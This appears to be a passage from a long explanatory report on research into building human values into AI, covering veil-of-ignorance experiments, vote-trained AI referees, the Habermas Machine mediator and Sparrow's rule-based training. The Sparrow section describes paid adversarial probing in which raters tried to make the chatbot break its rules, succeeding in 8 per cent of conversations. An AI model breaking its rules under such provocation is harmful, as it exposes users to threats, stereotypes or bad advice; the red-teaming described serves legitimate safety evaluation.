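An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6. For example, if 25 per cent of people who know their position choose this principle, their odds are 1 to 3. The veil would raise those odds to 2.6 to 3, or about 46 per cent. The two larger studies, whose plans the researchers registered in advance, give the best estimates. Their odds ratios are much smaller than the first study's, but still substantial.

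In study 5, where participants saw bar charts of each principle's results but no description in words, the veil made no significant difference to their choices. In a company summary, *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), Gabriel and McKee wrote that the preference for helping the worst-off appeared consistently in all five versions, a stronger claim than the paper's conclusion. Weidinger and colleagues think people may need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. This seems plausible, but it also means whoever writes the descriptions may influence the choice. For example, "help the most disadvantaged" and "collect as many trees as possible" are both accurate descriptions, but only the first sounds like a moral principle.

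### Fairness or insurance?

Someone behind the veil might help the worst-off out of fairness, or as insurance against turning out to be one of them. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice. Raters who did not know which participants had been behind the veil then marked the answers that mentioned fairness or equality. People behind the veil mentioned these more often in four of the five studies. One participant, not knowing which field to expect, "figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

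Among people behind the veil in study 1, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in their choice of principle, by a statistical measure of fit. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent, and political views for 2.5 per cent or less. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "it was fairer" is an obvious reason to give for helping the worst-off. The question about risk concerned their general attitudes, so it had no such direct link to the choice. Study 4 also somewhat supports the insurance explanation, because the veil had an effect even when people knew that the other players were bots, with no interests to treat fairly. In study 5, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often,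 but their choices did not differ significantly from those of other participants. Thinking about fairness may therefore be part of the explanation, but it isn't enough to produce the effect alone.

### Did people keep their choice?

Rawls expected that people who chose principles behind the veil of ignorance would still endorse them after learning their own position. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The interesting participants were those who had benefited from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it.

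Among such people in study 2, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil did so again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made that choice knowing their position. Of those who had chosen to maximise the total, 29 per cent repeated their choice if they had been behind the veil and 33 per cent if they had not. The veil also made people more likely to repeat their choice in studies 1 and 3, but not significantly in studies 4 and 5.

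However, many people who knew they had a sparse field had presumably chosen to help the worst-off because this helped them, so it's not surprising that they changed their minds when they got a dense field. People behind the veil could not have chosen for that reason. The result shows that choices made behind the veil were more stable, but not necessarily that the veil had changed people's values. The additional round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle.

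Stable choices are still useful to an AI developer. If people reject a principle as soon as it works against them, the developer will have to keep changing the system or force the principle on people who no longer accept it.

Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, but others still wanted to maximise the total, as Harsanyi would have predicted. A group making a real decision would need some way to settle this disagreement, such as a vote. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments on the distribution of income, people often preferred a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and the largest possible total above it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering people such mixtures, along with principles of equal treatment. Until someone does this, the result only shows which of the two principles people prefer, and they may prefer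 another to both.

### Does winning a vote make a rule fair?

People mostly voted for whatever paid them best. After voting in the investment game, players answered seven questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would leave everyone better off. The best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would leave them personally better off. Their answers about fairness and the good of the group also predicted votes, but much less strongly. The vote therefore mainly measured how many people gained from a rule.

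The vote still has value, because elections also let people protect their own interests, and a rule that most players want to keep has an advantage over one that a company imposes on them. But a vote gives people who lose by the rule no reason to think it fair, and Gabriel and Keeling's standard requires a process that the losers could also accept as fair. Combining the two studies could come closer to that standard. Players could try several rules from different positions, then vote before learning how many coins they would have in the games that counted.

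Someone must also decide that votes are the right thing to maximise. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues later trained an AI system to maximise the players' total earnings instead (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem*, 2024). Players received money from a shared pool that ran out if they returned too little. In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four for up to 40 rounds. With equal shares, only 5 per cent of games ended with all four players still receiving money. When shares depended on how much each player had returned, none did, because players who received little had little to return and were soon shut out.

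The AI system cut off players who returned too little, but usually let them back in after a short time. Groups under the AI system earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the best of three simple rules. Of the games run by the AI system, 65 per cent lasted to the end, and all four players were still taking part in 55 per cent of those. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule based on the AI system's behaviour. It performed about as well and players liked it better, so training the AI system to maximise earnings had not produced the most popular way of achieving them. A developer who wants both high earnings and popularity has to decide before training how much of one to give up for the other.

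*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) objects to calling the vote-winning method "Democratic AI". It describes the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argues that democracy also needs political leadership, organisations that represent different groups, and deliberation in which people can change their minds. An article in Communications of the ACM later repeated this criticism and extended it to Google DeepMind's work on AI-assisted deliberation.

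The objection is right that players could not talk to one another, propose a rule or appeal against one, and that the method treated their preferences as fixed facts to discover. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues largely accept the point in their 2025 review, *Deep mechanism design*. They call training on votes a limited version of democracy that overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, and they hope that language models could help people deliberate. The method can still be useful despite its poor name, because a parliament could debate a rule found this way as it would debate an economist's proposal.

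### What protects a minority?

A referee trained only to win votes may be able to win three players' votes by ruining the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which political philosophers call the tyranny of the majority. They argue that it is less acute in their game because most players were disadvantaged, as most people usually are when wealth is unequal. They also suggest adding protections for minorities to the training goal, much as constitutions protect minorities from elected governments.

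Their first reply is reasonable for a dispute about wealth, but it doesn't help a religious minority, or disabled people who need a service that most voters never use. Two other things protected the minority in the game. One was that the researchers built the referee's network to treat all four seats alike, so it could not adopt a rule such as "never pay player 2". This prevented arbitrary exclusion, although the referee could still treat players differently based on how many coins they had.

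The other was the richer player's power to stop giving. The referee trained on selfish simulated players favored only the majority, and failed because the majority needed the richer player's coins. A minority with nothing the majority needs would not have this power. If the fourth player had been poor and unable to contribute, the other three could have voted to share the whole fund among themselves in every round without losing anything.

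Adding protections to the training goal could help in that case, but the vote can't determine what those protections should be. Suppose the referee maximises the number of votes minus a penalty whenever any player's income falls below some minimum. Someone has to set the minimum and the penalty, and if the majority sets them, the minority is no safer than before. The veil of ignorance is more promising, since people who might turn out to be the fourth player have a reason to protect that player. But it works only for positions that people can imagine being in and believe they might really end up in.

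The experiment also chose the rule by weighted lottery, although the researchers describe it as a majority election. If three players voted for one rule and one for another, the first had a 75 per cent chance of governing the final rounds and the second had 25 per cent. Few real institutions would choose their tax laws this way, but the researchers did it to remove any reason to vote tactically. It also gave the minority some chance of getting its way, much like the weighted lottery for a kidney.

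### From small games to real institutions

The investment game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8. The researchers assigned the coins at random, so no richer player could claim to have earned them. In real tax disputes, many people believe they deserve their income, and they might react much more angrily to a rule that pays them 3.9 coins for giving 5. Players also could not leave, form alliances or hide their coins, as wealthy people can.

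Koster and colleagues raise further doubts. Players learned each rule by experience, and people sometimes choose differently when they read a description instead. Players also didn't know that one referee was an AI system, and might have preferred a human if they had known. The researchers, who say they are not proposing "AI government", think the method could suggest policies for elected representatives to consider, and that people should decide whether to use them.

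The veil studies have similar limits. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying they tested only one situation, in which an assistant shares out help with a harvest, and would like to see the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in other regions. Earlier veil experiments on wealth found fairly stable results across countries including India, Sweden, South Korea, Poland and the United States. But harvesting trees involves a single good that everyone wants more of. It is unclear what "the worst-off" would mean for an assistant deciding whether to keep a teenager's loss of faith from her parents, because the family disagrees about what counts as a harm.

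People outside a laboratory also know who they are. A developer can ask them to imagine that they don't, but the participants in these studies really did not know which field they would get. Random selection could recreate this uncertainty for some choices. A hospital, for example, could ask patients to choose a principle for an AI scheduling system before anyone knew who would need urgent treatment, although the patients would still know their age and existing illnesses.

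The voting method learns by trying rules on people, which is a practical problem when they could lose more than a few coins in a game. A bad rule for housing benefit, for example, could leave someone without a home. Balaguer and colleagues therefore limit their method to situations where it is safe to collect data under unfinished rules, and suggest starting with simulations in other situations. But simulated players imitate how people behaved under earlier rules, so they may not show how people would respond to a very different one.

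Tacchetti and colleagues consider the approach a proof of concept, and say that researchers in the field do not think AI-designed rules are ready for matters such as wealth redistribution or public health. They also warn that people may try to manipulate the training if they know their behaviour will shape the rule. In the investment game, a richer player could refuse to give under every rule except the one most generous to them, so that training would produce a referee that favoured rich players. Players have little incentive to do this when £8 is at stake, but someone with a large tax bill might have more.

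## Can a language model help a divided group agree?

Players in the investment game could vote but not talk, so they couldn't persuade each other. In real politics people also argue, and they sometimes change their minds or find that they disagree less than they thought. Google DeepMind researchers have built language-model systems to help with this part of politics. The systems read the opinions of a small group's members on a public question, then draft a statement that the whole group might endorse.

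### A model that writes for several people at once

Training from human feedback usually produces a single reward model for everyone, which hides disagreements among the raters. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues instead trained a reward model that makes a separate prediction for each person (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022).

The researchers started with 152 handwritten questions about British public life, such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, used these as examples to generate more. The researchers removed any questions that seemed likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers, which left 2,922. They then recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of four or five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question, read several candidate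 statements for the group, and rated each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

Bakker and colleagues used the ratings to train two models. The first, a version of Chinchilla, writes candidate statements. They fine-tuned it on statements that people had rated highly for quality, whatever their position, so that it would keep proposing a range of positions. The second, the reward model, takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and scores how likely that person is to agree with the statement.

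To answer a new question, the first model writes 16 statements and the reward model scores each of them once for every member of the group. A formula from welfare economics then combines the scores for each statement:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

n is the number of people, uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, and α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0, W is the average score. At α = 1, W is the geometric mean, which is the formula's limit. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score. For example, if three people's predicted scores are 7, 6 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5 and 4 for another, the first has the higher average (5, against about 4.7), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4.6, against 4.4) and the higher minimum (4, against 2).

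Choosing α therefore means siding with Harsanyi, who favoured the average, or Rawls, who favoured the worst-off. In the experiments, however, the choice made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing statements for their average appeal already took dissenters into account. The choice might matter more in a larger or more hostile group, because everyone in the group was on the same side for about half of these questions.

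In one test, 189 people in groups of four rated three of the model's statements along with the opinions of the other three members. They preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time, or 59.5 per cent on topics the researchers had kept out of training. This was a fairly easy test, since people had written the opinions to express their own views rather than win over the group. More impressively, on questions that divided a group, the model produced at least one statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with in 41 per cent of rounds.

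A model could achieve this by writing platitudes that suit any group. To check for this, the researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than the others did, but rated quality about the same. So the statements did depend on whose opinions the model was given. But the gap is modest, and Bakker and colleagues accept that people may also have liked the statements because they were sensible and well written.

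### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned this model into a full procedure for discussion. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who did much to develop the theory of deliberative democracy. The theory holds that political decisions get their legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal citizens. The procedure copies "caucus mediation", in which a mediator sees each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

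1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the group several statements to compare.
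5. The people rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine uses the opinions, the critiques and the initial statement to write revised statements, and the people rank these too.
8. Each person chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and participants know that an algorithm writes the statements. They vote on every draft they see. The simulated votes decide only which drafts they are shown, though this still gives the system some power.

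The main change from 2022 is in step 4, which combines rankings instead of scores. This avoids comparing different people's scores and leaves less room for exaggeration, but rankings can produce majority cycles.

### How the Schulze method breaks a cycle

Suppose nine people rank three draft statements:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
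| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six of the nine prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Ann, Bill and Cath produced the same kind of cycle when they voted on what an assistant should tell a girl's parents. Their three majorities were all two to one, which gave no reason to favour any option. Here the majorities differ in size, and the Schulze method uses those differences.

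It compares options using chains of majorities that lead from one option to another, and each chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. A beats B directly with a strength of 6. The only chain from B back to A goes through C, with majorities of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5 and A ranks above B. The chain from A to C goes through B, with majorities of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. C beats A directly with a strength of only 5, so A also ranks above C and wins.

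In effect, the method overrides the narrowest majority, the five people who would rather have C than A.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because near-duplicates do not split the vote under it. This matters when one model writes all the candidate statements. If four people preferred statement A and three preferred B, A would win a simple count of first choices. But if the model also wrote a near-copy of A, and two of A's supporters ranked the copy first, A and its copy would get two votes each and B would win with three. The Schulze method would still pick A or its copy.

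But the rankings in step 4 are only predictions. Suppose the reward model wrongly placed B above A for the last two people. B would then appear to beat A by five to four and C by seven to two, so it would win. If the group saw only B, its members could not correct the mistake by choosing A. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that such errors could fall mostly on people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

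### What the experiments found

Altogether, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part in training or testing the machine. These were the main tests:

| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 | Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure, run three times | 1,692 | People preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time, and agreement within groups rose |
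| Revision with and without the critiques | 245 | People ranked statements higher when the machine had used the critiques |
| Reading one another's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | Agreement within groups did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose by a similar amount |

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers picked one member of each group at random, taught that person to write group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine received critiques, so the test compared first drafts rather than whole mediations. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words versus 105, but even after adjusting for length, the researchers found that people endorsed them more strongly.

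A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view. The abstract calls the machine's statements more "unbiased", which seems to refer to the panel's impression that they were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The most useful difference may be speed, because the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

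To measure agreement, the researchers asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They scored each group by the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, which is roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in one out of every five groups. In the first run of the full procedure, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

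Participants' own reports are also consistent with a real but limited effect. They said their view had not changed in 60 per cent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent.

Groups did not come together when people only read each other's opinions, so the shared statement seems to have mattered. But because people in that test could not reply to one another, it gives no evidence that the machine works better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so a good statement may help a group whether a person or a machine writes it.

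The citizens' assembly tested the machine on a more representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views shifted more weakly on three other questions and did not change on Brexit.

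Separate groups moved in the same direction, so the machine might have caused the shift. Tessler and colleagues tested this by checking whether groups moved further when more of the machine's statements leaned towards "agree", and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but every group in the assembly used the same machine, so the test could miss a bias that affected them all equally.

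### Did minorities get a fair share?

About three-quarters of rounds in the main runs began with some disagreement. To see whose views ended up in the statements, Tessler and colleagues used a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They drew a line through this space from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree" and found where each opinion and group statement fell along it.

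If opinions are placed on a line, with the minority's at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement that gave everyone equal weight would fall at the majority's share of the group. Minorities made up 29 per cent of these groups on average. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36, which would move a statement from 0.71 to 0.64. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement tends to suit the majority, the minority objects, and the revision then moves some way towards the minority's view.

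This measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own stance. It also describes the text and not people's beliefs. On balance, beliefs moved towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Dissenters therefore gained influence over the wording even as some of them joined the majority. Whether that is a good result depends on why they changed their minds, and the experiments give only indirect evidence of their reasons.

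### Agreement on words

People can endorse the same statement and still want different things. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues published a randomly chosen example in which participants considered whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution and deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. A third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model generated a statement that began with the view that the current limits were appropriate, followed by calls for stricter enforcement near places such as schools and more education about fuel and pollution.

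The statement mentions something each person cares about, but it endorses the current limits even though two of the three had asked for at least some of them to be lowered. A transport minister who read only the statement would not know that anyone had asked for a change. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous or use it to justify an unwarranted decision.

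In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that this danger is part of the design. The machine has to produce an agreement, so a discussion cannot end with people discovering that two positions are irreconcilable. He also thinks it treats the agreement as final, when democratic decisions should always stay open to challenge.

The first criticism is stronger than the second. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to debate, amend or reject. They also point out that a statement can record a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement would have served the speed-limit group much better. However, the designers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and a vague statement can get more endorsement than an honest account of a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues expect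 this problem to get worse in large groups, where aiming for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

Participants in these experiments also didn't have to act on what they endorsed. Agreeing that childcare should be better, for example, doesn't commit a group to paying for it. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision depended on the result.

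### Deliberation without conversation

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote and voted alone, and exchanged views only through the machine. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call this "deliberation without citizens". People who changed their minds did so after reading a text that an algorithm had selected for its acceptability, not because a fellow citizen had answered their argument.

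They also consider the machine's name a mistake. Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that, for Habermas, people must enter a discussion open to agreement, but the discussion doesn't have to produce it, and that he called consensus "unattainable". Before his death, Habermas himself complained that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to a newspaper report summarised in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). The critic Alex Ross, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), wrote that Habermas had given no permission and was "horrified".

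Private mediation by a language model has advantages. People who write alone face less pressure to conform, and a confident speaker cannot dominate them. In post-experiment surveys, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, and almost none felt pushed towards a view. But Tessler and colleagues concede that the method may fail to build trust and empathy, which a group may need later to carry out its agreement. For neighbours who must share a road for the next twenty years, trust and empathy could matter more than the wording of the agreement.

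Other researchers have kept the group conversation and used AI to prepare people for it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before talking with their group, some people reflected on the topic with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of groups whose members had reflected alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that the average group with the chatbot did better than about 62 per cent of groups that skipped reflection. The effect is modest, but it was largest in groups that disagreed, and people also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them.

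*Agora* (2026) presents a system that uses AI characters based on real people's opinions to teach people to find consensus themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) instead lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that the Habermas Machine speeds up the mediator's work but participants still have to read, write and come back. This would make it easier to include busy people, but it would also remove most of their remaining chances to learn from those they disagree with.

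These are new designs rather than repeats of the original tests. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the comparison with human mediators, so the main results still rest on one team's experiments in one country.

### Who runs the mediator?

Whoever runs such a system chooses the questions, the participants and the data that trains the reward model. For the 2024 experiments, the researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and kept about 5,500 after review. Palomo Hernández notes that the samples asked whether horoscopes are good for people, but not how to regulate big technology companies. He accepts that choosing questions is not strictly part of the system, and that participants could choose their own. He also suspects that research like this improves the public image of AI and weakens demands for regulation, which would suit Google.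 He gives no direct evidence that Google's interests influenced the design, but a company with a stake in political decisions is a poor choice to run the process that makes them.

Larger groups would give the operator more power. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could work at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten cluster statements. Residents could inspect the statements at each level more easily than if a model read 1,000 opinions at once. But if each level simply followed a majority of six out of ten, a view could win with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. The machine is designed to find compromises, so it should do better than this, but the result could still depend on who sits where. Random seating would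 prevent an operator from exploiting that.

Participants can also manipulate the process. The machine's design assumes that people are sincere, and its revised statements lean towards dissenters, so someone who is fairly content might learn to exaggerate their objections. Tessler and colleagues call for tests of such strategies, and they leave open who should train and run a mediator in public life. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation, which makes it harder to give a public body that role.

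Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that the Habermas Machine's designers have so far used it only in experiments and say they do not intend to use it publicly. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a pilot of a related system, DELiberationIO, with the government of Washington, D.C.

### From a group statement to a rule for an AI system

The Habermas Machine helps people agree on public questions such as the voting age. It does not choose principles for an AI system, and its designers' papers do not report training Gemini or any other assistant on its statements. A developer would have to take several further steps to use it to choose such principles.

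The group would need to discuss how an AI system should behave, and its members would need to know enough to judge. The machine doesn't check facts or provide information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed, and considers human oversight of the process important. Most people have opinions about taxes, but few have thought about what an assistant should do when a fifteen-year-old asks for help hiding her loss of faith. The group's members would need to see examples of what the assistant might do and hear what could go wrong. Tessler and colleagues think an AI system could supply vetted information, but warn that it might also steer people.

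The statement would also have to be precise enough to train on. A divided family might all endorse "the assistant should respect a young person's privacy while recognising parents' legitimate concerns", but that wouldn't help a rater choose between an answer that keeps the girl's secret and one that reveals it. Training needs a principle that settles such choices, but training a system to win endorsement may favour statements that leave them open. A developer could test the statement by checking whether several raters from outside the group chose the same answers when using it. Where they differed, the developer could take the question back to the group.

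Participants would need to see how the model behaved after training, because people who approve a principle may reject the behavior it produces. The developer would also have to say in advance what it would do with the group's decision. Otherwise it could keep the statements it liked and ignore the rest.

Anthropic took some of these steps with a different method in its Collective Constitutional AI project, which trained a language model on principles drawn from the company's public vote on chatbot rules. Voters judged short, separate statements, and no mediator helped them reconcile their differences. The Habermas Machine could in principle have helped them look for agreement on the rules that divided them, but nobody appears to have published an attempt to combine the two methods.

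## How are rules written, trained into a model and tested?

Agreeing on a rule doesn't change an AI system until a developer trains the system to follow it. DeepMind, as the company was then named, tried this in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could search Google for evidence to display with its answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sparrow was trained on 23 written rules. Weidinger, Isaac and Gabriel were co-authors, so ethicists took part in the engineering. The paper appeared two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Sparrow's scores are now only of historical interest. Its method is still worth following step by step because most of the steps involve a choice about values.

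### Where Sparrow's rules came from

Glaese and colleagues wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they broke these goals down into rules. Sparrow should not make threats, claim to have feelings, or "build a relationship with the user". It should not offer financial advice, though it could answer general questions about investment. Each rule was short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

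The three goals came from Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" formula. Glaese and colleagues replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. Anthropic had chosen its three words because they "seem to capture the majority of what we want from an aligned AI". *Desired behaviors*, a 2025 review of where such criteria come from, points out the substitution and objects that Anthropic's reason is circular, since the words are supposed to define what an aligned AI is.

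The untrained model rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so Glaese and colleagues had few failures to base rules on. They drew their rules from research on the harms of language models, including a classification by Weidinger and colleagues, and from published definitions of abusive language and microaggressions. They consulted an in-house legal expert about medical, legal and financial advice. They did not ask the public, and they warned that the rules would need to be expanded substantially before use in a real product.

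### Paying people to break the rules

Raters did two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. In the other, which Glaese and colleagues call adversarial probing, each rater tried to make the chatbot break one assigned rule, then judged whether it had.

To find out whether specific rules were useful, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, people tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, and their instructions listed the specific harms. People given the general rule seldom asked for financial advice, even though it was on their list.

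Two new raters then judged each conversation again. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had said something "harmful". Precise wording therefore reduced the room for judgement, but left a good deal. The general rule was still useful, because people using it found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered.

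### One score for appeal and another for obedience

Glaese and colleagues trained two reward models. The preference model scores a reply by how much raters would like it. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. Since the rule is part of the input, a single model can check every rule. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule model would correctly identify which was which about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a model trained only to label whole conversations safe or unsafe.

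Sparrow used both scores when it answered. It drafted eight replies, four of them based on search results, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

S = e^p/(e^p + e^m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each q is the probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

Suppose one reply has average appeal and certainly follows all 23 rules. Its value is 0.5. A second reply is one point more appealing, which gives it a value of 0.73 before the rules are applied. It certainly follows 22 rules but has only a 10 per cent chance of following the last. The formula multiplies its value by 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90, so it ends with 0.66 and ranks above the first reply. A rule works as a veto only if the reply is certain to break it. The formula would therefore favour a slightly more appealing reply that is very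 likely a threat, although nothing in the wording of "do not make statements which are threatening" suggests that it should.

Reinforcement learning involved a similar trade-off, because Sparrow's reward was the sum of its preference score and its average rule score, both put on a common scale. When the researchers trained a version for preference alone, people liked its replies much more but could also make it break the rules more often. Adding the rule scores and practice with hostile conversations gave the lowest rate of violations, and people still clearly preferred the result to the original model.

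People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Training improved how well it followed some rules, but not those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from upsetting material, which may have left users less protected. Web searches also turned up convincing support for bad answers. Many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them.

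A chatbot can also obey a rule in every conversation and still defeat the rule's purpose. Sparrow might never say that women make bad scientists, but hardly ever mention a woman when someone asks about notable scientists. A rater who sees one conversation at a time can't notice this. Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns by asking questions that gave too little information to answer, to which a biased model gives the stereotyped answer. On a scale where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype, the average score rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it. The trained model seems to have become less likely to say "I don't know".

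### Rules from the people a chatbot might harm

Sparrow's designers wrote rules against insulting minorities without asking members of those minorities what they found insulting. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *STELA*. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, with separate groups for women (12 people), Latino people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asian people (12).

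1. Experts on abuse against each community listed typical themes, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. A language model then played both user and chatbot to produce conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones.
2. Participants rated the chatbot's replies for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again.
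3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When someone said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. After merging similar rules, they had 38.
4. Experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues compared the result with the rules for Sparrow, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. These are some of the categories, with the share of each set that falls into them:

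| Subject of the rule | STELA | Sparrow | Claude | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 38% | 30% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 17% | 5% | 7% |
| Humility, such as not making assumptions about the user | 13% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Human rights | 0% | 0% | 11% | 13% |

These communities may still care about harm and human rights. Participants were reacting to particular conversations, and the researchers had left out the most toxic ones, so participants who saw no threats had little reason to ask for a rule against them. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, found a similar pattern in other data. People explaining their choice between two AI replies wrote mostly about direct and correct answers, but they wrote much more about fairness and safety when describing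 in general terms how AI should behave. The interest in impartiality may also come partly from the samples, which were all about how a chatbot treats some group. Without a comparison group that discussed the same conversations, it is hard to separate the effect of the community from that of the method.

The participants' reasons are the more valuable result. In one sample, a chatbot said there was a shortage of African Americans in technology because they had less access to computers and the internet, which it attributed to "socio-economic factors". A participant called this partly correct but said it overlooked state governments that don't provide the same services to Black schools. In another sample, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship. A participant worried that such an answer could put someone off higher education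 altogether. Sparrow's rules included one about financial advice, but a rater would not have known from it to look for a discouraging guess about a scholarship.

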